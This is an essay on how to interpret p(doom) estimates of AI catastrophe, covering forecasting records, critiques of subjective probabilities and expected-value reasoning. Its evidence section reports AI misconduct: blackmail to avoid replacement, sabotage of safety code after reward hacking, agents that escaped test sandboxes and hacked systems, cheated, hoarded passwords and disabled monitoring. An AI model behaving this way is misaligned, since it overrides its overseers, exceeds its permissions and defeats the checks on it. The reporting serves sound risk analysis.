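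A much larger sample of arguments supports the same conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests had expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and compared them in pairs. Opponents disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts or values. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction is unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast may not be typical, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their opinions.

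### What a forecasting record can show

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had been settled by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

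That is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. Across all the questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Tournament participants with good short-term records were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those with bad ones.

Shendruk says that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. But combining them did help on the settled questions, where the group median beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation. However, a median cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If most experts share the same mistaken picture of superintelligence, asking more of them won't help.

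Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy occur. Testing a small probability this way takes far more events. If each of n independent events has probability p, the chance that none of them happens is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a forecaster gives each of n events a probability of p, and none of them happens. To be 95% confident that such events are no more common than the forecaster said, we need n to be large enough that the chance of seeing none would be only 5% if the true rate were p.

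| Stated probability | Forecasts needed, with no event |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction by 2100) | 787 |
| 0.0001% (superforecasters, extinction by 2030) | about 3 million |

No forecaster has close to three million settled predictions, so we can't use a superforecaster's record to check whether "one in a million" should have been "one in ten thousand".

Overestimates of small risks are hard to catch too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from overall scores which of the two was better, and they call such overestimates empirically undetectable. That is too strong, because someone who looked only at the rival's 1% forecasts would see those events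 happen about half as often as forecast, and a couple of thousand of these forecasts would probably be enough to notice.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether skill at judging elections, wars and treaties, about which forecasters have plenty of evidence, carries over to a superintelligence. Even a perfect record on rare political events wouldn't settle this. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 also can't be scored fairly, because they can be checked only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast will get the best score.

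### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why. The latest round on risk ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

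| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way improves on a bare p(doom) because it separates a person's view of how fast AI will progress from their view of what would follow. Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

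The 2022 experts gave a 12% chance of the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel is therefore, if anything, less worried, even though AI improved faster over those four years than most of the 2022 experts expected. The most likely reason is that FRI asked different people. The 30 experts in 2022 had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk and may have been unusually alarmed.

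In the new round, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. So the superforecasters expect AI to do serious damage, although in 2022 they doubted that it would kill everyone.

A 2026 project that Tetlock is part of, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, asks AI systems to make the forecasts. The economist and columnist Tim Harford gives its results in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). The systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and people will be able to check those forecasts. But nobody has tested the systems' judgement about extinction either, and they learned from much the same arguments that people read.

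Surveys define catastrophe differently, which makes their estimates hard to compare. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so this result is less alarming than it seems next to FRI's 1%.

### The case against using any of these numbers

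Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all such estimates. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that each fails for extinction by AI.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers, for example, predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, who form the reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of them shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that how closely an event resembles past cases is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to wider classes of event, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters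 can do useful work on such events. But they think extinction by AI resembles past events much less than the Soviet collapse did.

A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No theory connects AI's abilities to loss of control in that way.

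That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Their written reasons were ones anyone might give, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might go into space for resources and leave us alone.

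Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range. They leave aside biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. That political principle gives no reason to think the risk is low.

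Some of the replies miss their argument. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But they say they largely agree with Alexander, who had defended such probabilities earlier that year in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Alexander defends numerical probabilities by arguing that people already express degrees of belief with words such as "unlikely", and that a number expresses them more clearly. The number doesn't have to indicate how much the person giving it knows. Someone can give 50% to heads both on a fair coin and on a coin biased in an unknown direction. The practice works for good forecasters, since about a fifth of the one-off events to which they give 20% happen. This answers the objection that a unique event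 can't have a probability, but it doesn't show that anybody is good at estimating this particular probability, which is the point Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

Hickman (2024) replies more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities are a useful complement to scenarios, even for rare and unprecedented events, and that they let the public see who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. The second benefit applies much less to forecasts of extinction than to forecasts of AI's abilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour.

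Their own advice has a weakness. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and "even if the risk is negligible". A town that followed this rule would build only those flood defences that would be worth having if it never flooded. That is sensible if floods are very unlikely, but otherwise the town will leave out the defences it most needs. So the rule works best if the risk is low, and by their own account nobody can know whether it is. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the probability of something that has never happened. Their argument is convincing against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't support treating the risk as zero.

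### Personal estimates in public

Survey respondents at least answer a fixed question, whereas public figures often give a p(doom) without stating the question. Shendruk lists several figures under the heading of human extinction: above 0% for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; 10–25% for Amodei; 10–30% for Musk; above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; and above 95% for Yudkowsky. Altman's figure rules out only a probability of zero, and Amodei's also covers outcomes other than extinction.

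Paul Christiano showed in April 2023 how much the definition matters, in a post called *My views on "doom"*.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Most humans die within ten years of people building powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

A journalist could have reported his p(doom) as either 20% or 46% without misquoting him. He warned that these were best guesses and did not come from a calibrated model.

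Listeners usually don't hear that warning. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) writes that in the subculture around LessWrong, and possibly in Silicon Valley, a 20% chance of AI killing everyone means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most people encounter expert probabilities in rain forecasts, opinion polls and the odds for surgery, so they assume that the expert followed a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admitted to having guessed, you would be angry even if the guess was honest.

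This is a better version of the complaint that Gold and Shendruk make. Gold accepts that such numbers can help technical people compare and revise their beliefs, and objects only to announcing them to everyone else. Shendruk goes further and calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. Valentine accepts that people will state hunches, but asks them to prevent the misunderstanding.

Harford doubts that the numbers are useful even to people who understand them, and says people often use forecasts as small talk or to get attention. He quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford also tells of a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if they were right, they had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops.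 He says they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. Harford thinks a good story can be more useful than an accurate number, and so disagrees with critics such as Ball, who want fewer stories about AI.

People also interpret the same estimate differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think that label would fit a figure about a thousand times lower.

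A number can also change as people repeat it. Shendruk, among others, confused Hubinger's deadline, "within the next decade", with Coxon's, "by the end of the decade".

| Retelling | Deadline | Whose estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* | Ten years | An Anthropic researcher's |
| The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) | "within the decade" in the summary, "within the next decade" in the text | Hubinger's |
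| Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* | 2030 in the headline, the next decade in the text | Coxon's in the headline, Hubinger's in the text |
| The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) | 2030 | Nobody's, in the headline |

The change makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years.

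### Words instead of numbers

Valentine suggests several ways to avoid the misunderstanding. A speaker can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but journalists tend to quote only the number. A speaker can cite a survey, which is accurate but leaves out what the speaker thinks. Or a speaker can describe the risk in words, such as "a small but serious chance".

Christiano gave a verbal estimate at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where, Forbes Australia reported, he said that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He specified both an outcome and a deadline, which many p(doom) figures don't, and his statement is clearly a judgment rather than a calculation. But it is unclear what probability "high" stands for. Some listeners will take it to mean "more likely than not", while others will allow for a much lower probability, because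 "risk" also covers how bad the outcome would be, and people call even a 5% chance of dying in an operation high.

Intelligence analysts met this problem in 1951, when an American report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that an official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

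Official definitions of probability phrases don't ensure that readers understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what such phrases meant in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. The answers were closer to the intended meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

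Speakers on AI could do the same. In September Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the near term, and two months later he called the risk "high". If he had given a probability range with each phrase, his listeners would have known whether he had become more worried or had only chosen a different word.

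## Tests and incidents as evidence for the premises

A forecaster may also become more worried after learning something new. Nobody can observe what a superintelligence would do, but several premises of the argument for extinction are partly about systems that already exist. By late 2026, researchers had evidence on whether AI was becoming much more capable, whether training gave it aims that its makers did not intend, and whether it acted on those aims.

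### How far an observation should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | true) / P(observation | false)

Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. A ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

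| Chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | 10% becomes, if we see it | 10% becomes, if we don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% | 8.6% |

The hypothesis predicts the observation equally strongly in the first two rows. The evidence is weaker in the second row because people who reject the hypothesis expected much the same thing. So two people can agree on what happened but disagree about how much it matters, because they disagree about how strongly each side's view predicted it. That is hard to judge fairly afterwards, so predictions people wrote down beforehand are especially useful.

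### Rapid progress on tasks that computers can check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long they took. Most of the tasks involve software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

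METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the rate METR measured, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so an error of that size matters little to the trend.

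A bigger problem is that real work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay could be much longer.

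The models also did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. One likely reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check it.

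The same kind of training has produced gains in mathematics, where computers can check the solutions. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when researchers choose a new direction.

All this is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall. But it provides almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be deadly, because people who expect a safe superintelligence also predicted rapid progress. It can still raise someone's p(doom) by making superintelligence seem more likely to arrive soon.

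### Aims that nobody intended

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security class, the trained model did not give such answers.

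A less worrying explanation is that the model had learned to play a villain, a type of character found in its training text, and had no goal of its own. That might make it less persistent than an AI with a settled goal. But the researchers had not tried to teach it that role, and a model that plays a villain while controlling real systems could still do harm.

Researchers at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that the company uses. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also started doing things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the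 model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The experiment supports the premise that training can produce unintended aims, but the simple remedy counts somewhat against the premise that nobody will correct them in time.

The blackmail that Yudkowsky and Soares cite comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which 16 models worked for fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had written the story to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so we can't infer from the 96% how often an AI would do this in a real company.

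In one version of the experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. If the models had simply recognised a drama and acted it out, we would expect the reverse. What a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, but the result is a reason to suspect that tests make models look safer than they are.

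Even someone who thinks unintended aims are rare and easy to fix would expect researchers to be able to produce them on purpose. These experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that training can produce unintended aims than that it usually produces deadly ones, which is the claim Grace doubts.

### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment with somebody else's cryptocurrency. In both cases, the model's written reasoning before it acted included doubts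 about whether it should.

The most serious incident, apparently the one Coxon mentioned to CNN, happened in July. During tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work on, communicated with one another, and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were mainly looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI had deliberately run them with reduced safeguards.

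OpenAI also blames the agents' refusal to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had. This fits the explanation that agents got stuck and looked for help elsewhere much better than it fits a general desire to escape.

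But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this sort of behaviour, though here it was small in scale and often clumsy. Many agents found the right answer by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, without improving their scores, because they wrongly thought the scoring program would reject that answer.

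Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, see the hacking incidents as failures of security. In their opinion article *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Opinion: Is 'Superintelligence' Near?"), they object that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI is responsible, but weak security does not explain why the agents tried to break in. OpenAI's request that they hack does not fully explain it either, since other agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

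The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suggests that automated graders missed cheating in earlier training and so rewarded it. OpenAI's own review found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training reinforced it. If so, OpenAI unintentionally trained its models to cheat, which supports the premise about unintended aims. However, the aim here was a high score, which is very different from an aim that leaves no room for people.

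Counting each incident as separate evidence would overstate their combined weight, because they come from one company and mostly from the same two months. Nineteen independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a probability from 10% to 78%. If the same training methods caused most of the incidents, together they are worth little more than one or two such observations.

The incidents also don't show how often such things happen. OpenAI reports them voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that existing American transparency laws would not cover them. OpenAI discovered some of the incidents only months later, so a growing list may partly reflect better detection.

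METR keeps a wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. In 25 cases an agent both knowingly exceeded its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is reassuring about whether problems can be corrected in time, but it may not last. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than before.

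### What each side expected

| Expectation | What had happened by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bostrom (2014): AIs with many different goals will seek resources | Some OpenAI agents gathered access and passwords |
| Carlsmith (2021): smaller accidents will probably give warning | OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" |
| Grace (2022): dangerous systems will first cause smaller trouble for their makers | OpenAI delayed training runs and tightened its safeguards |
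| Barnett and colleagues (2025): if the book were right, we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone | OpenAI's agents broke rules mostly to complete tasks |

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Grace all expected trouble of this kind, although Grace doubts that doom is likely, so the incidents give little reason to prefer one view over the other. The incidents are much harder to reconcile with the claim in Reason's review that language models cannot act in the world.

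Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat blackmail as confirming their view but good behaviour as only weak evidence against it. That asymmetry can be legitimate. If blackmail has a 20% chance of occurring under their view and a 5% chance otherwise, seeing it raises the probability of their view from 10% to 31%, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 8.6%. But they must give good behaviour some weight, because if seeing blackmail would make their view more probable, not seeing it must make their view at least slightly less probable.

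Small amounts of evidence can add up. Ten independent tests of this kind, all with good results, would reduce a probability of 10% to about 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the tests are not independent, because every model that still depends on people has the same reason to behave well, whatever its goals. On this view, we should expect good behaviour until AI is much stronger, and seeing it in a thousand chatbots is little more evidence than seeing it in one.

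This reply leaves one prediction that nobody can safely test in advance, which is what an AI will do once it can win. Researchers can still check the rest of the theory. They can look for unintended goals inside models, compare how models behave when they think they are being watched and when they don't, and see whether a fault returns after engineers have fixed it. The theory would lose support if generation after generation of models turned out to have the intended goals, and methods for finding hidden goals worked on models in which researchers had planted some.

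The reply also limits what proponents can fairly cite the July incident for. The incident is evidence for unintended aims, but it is also some evidence against the idea that those particular models were hiding a long-term plan, because an AI waiting for its chance would not break into Hugging Face, gain nothing and get caught.

"Much stronger" also needs a definition. One candidate is the point at which AI could keep itself running without people. If proponents said what they expect to see before that point, others could hold them to it. If they moved the threshold each time a more capable model behaved well, they would make an otherwise testable claim untestable.

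### El Louadi's three missing phenomena

In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed any of three things the argument for extinction requires: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. A year later, the claim had become doubtful for the first two.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR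 had found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of speed inside a company full of researchers isn't the sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction that El Louadi was asking for. But he also argued that progress showed no acceleration and that AI contributed nothing essential to it, and METR's finding contradicts both points. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because AI might speed up research through many short tasks.

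Without any person telling them to, OpenAI's agents reasoned about how the company would score them, divided work among themselves and collected access for later use. This is at least a crude form of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense.

El Louadi is right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that resists every fix. But we should expect not to have seen it yet whether the theory is true or false, so its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He also argues that sixty years without these phenomena are a Bayesian reason for doubt. For most of those years no computer could have done AI research, so even a firm believer in self-improvement would not have expected to see it. Only the last few years are informative, and anyone who counted the absence of self-improvement in those years as evidence against it should count the first signs of it as evidence in favour.

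### Conquistadors and other precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, uses historical cases as evidence for each. It cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, and the Normans in England to show that a small but more capable group can take over a large society. To show that groups with different goals all seek power, it cites revolutionary movements, the medieval Catholic Church, and government departments that kept expanding.

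The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are precedents for a small force overthrowing a much larger society, an idea critics call pure fantasy. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Inca Empire. The conquests also show how divisions on the weaker side can help an invader. Cortés relied on local allies, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war and after an epidemic.

The essay's cases are much weaker evidence of how often a stronger party takes over, because the author chose ones in which the pattern had "already caused serious harm". Someone who searches all of history for disasters will find plenty whether they are the usual result or a rare one, so the likelihood ratio of such a list is close to 1. The author also wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which makes a long list easier to produce.

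Counterexamples are easy to find. The essay cites the European division of Africa and Portugal's conquests, but Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578. Religious orders that stayed out of politics also take up less space in history books than those that advised kings. A fairer study would first define a class, such as every invasion by a much better-armed force, and then count the results for control and survival separately. The Aztecs and Incas lost their empires, but millions of their descendants are alive, so their history is a better precedent for losing control than for extinction. The essay's examples of invasive species, such as the brown tree snake in Guam, are closer precedents for extinction, but the victims were animals that could not organise a defence.

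Even with a complete count, we would not know whether a superintelligence is comparable to the Spaniards, who arrived with their own ambitions, whereas engineers will have at least tried to choose an AI's goals. Sceptics who list past technologies that people wrongly feared face the same difficulties. They may have left out fears that proved justified, and their lists cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

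## How companies and governments decide without agreed probabilities

Nobody can establish how probable an AI catastrophe is, but companies and governments still have to decide what to build, test and forbid. They can often do this without an agreed number. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% doesn't need to know whether today's chance is 40% or 80%. A precise estimate matters only when the probability is near the point where the decision would change.

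### The break-even point

Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the probability of a loss L by an amount Δp. It prevents an expected loss of Δp × L, so it is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C, or Δp > C / L

A measure breaks even if it lowers the probability of the loss by C / L, however high that probability is to begin with. A p(doom) of 20% therefore doesn't justify paying for a measure that would leave it at 20%.

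Gowers applies this kind of reasoning to the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose advisory panel he has joined. Tsimerman, who wrote the omnicide stories with Critch, set up the institute after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and announcing that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion). This is correct only if he means 0.1 percentage points, because reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would save 820,000 expected lives.

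If the institute costs $100 million and a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American government departments typically assume, it would break even by reducing the risk of extinction by about one in 820 million. Nobody can tell whether an institute would lower the risk by one in a thousand, by one in a billion or not at all, so the case for funding it is weaker than this low threshold makes it look. Gowers's claim is conditional, and he doesn't estimate the effect.

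If a measure removes a fraction f of a risk p, it reduces the risk by Δp = f × p and breaks even when p = C / (f × L). The table compares two measures, with invented costs and effects. The last two columns use the final median probabilities from the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, treated here as chances that everyone dies.

| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Cost, in lives | Break-even p(doom) | At 0.12% | At 20% |
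| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory testing | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0125% | Worth it | Worth it |
| A long global halt | 50% | 20 million | 0.5% | Not worth it | Worth it |

The gap between the two groups makes no difference to the decision about testing, but it determines the decision about the halt. Research that could move either group's p(doom) past 0.5% would therefore be worth paying for, but further research on p(doom) would not help anyone who only had to decide about testing.

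People can still disagree about testing because they disagree about f. If AIs with bad goals would behave well in every test, f is close to zero. It could even be negative if good results encouraged a company to build something more dangerous.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a loss gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks the stranger has a one in a quadrillion chance of keeping the promise. His expected gain is still 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the stranger can promise more days.

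Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk is open to the same trick. They quote Bostrom's calculation about the 10⁵⁴ people who might live if humanity spreads through space. Bostrom writes that, given a 1% chance of such a future, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The figures they quote actually give about 10³² lives, which is a trillion times his result. An error of that size doesn't change the conclusion, which suggests that no evidence about the risk could change it either.

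It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain. Someone offers to multiply the number by ten if you accept a 1% lower chance of success, and this seems a good trade. But after 2,000 such trades the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse an enormous gain because of a very slight drop in probability. Some philosophers therefore accept every trade, a position known as fanaticism, and Cremer and Kemp grant that there are good reasons to defend it.

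One suggested practical solution is to ignore any risk below a threshold of plausibility. This would prevent Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward persuades someone to hand over their wallet. But the threshold has to apply to the total risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If a government ignored each risk below one in 10,000, a thousand laboratories could each add a risk of one in 100,000, and together they would add about 1%.

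Advocates of AI safety usually reply that extinction by AI isn't that improbable. Cremer and Kemp say this evades the problem, since it relies on doubtful estimates and doesn't say what to do about dangers that really are far-fetched. They are right about the general problem, but a government deciding about AI doesn't have to solve it, because the table above counted only people alive today and the lowest probability in it was about one in 800.

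Pascal's mugging can still be a problem even if the risk is 10%, because the effect of one donation or one career may be only a billionth. The case for giving that donation or choosing that career then depends on a tiny probability. A government is in a better position than a single donor because it can assess a whole programme, whose effect might be large enough to notice.

### Cremer and Kemp's other objections

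Cremer and Kemp also object to using expected value when the probabilities are only moderately small. They think it works worst where people know least about the probabilities, which is where the field uses it most. Like Shendruk, they complain that a number makes a personal guess look scientific. Their example is the one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century that Toby Ord gives in his book *The Precipice*. People can also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, as well as how probable it is. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived peacefully for a billion years without major technological progress, so a permanent ban on AI might be one too.

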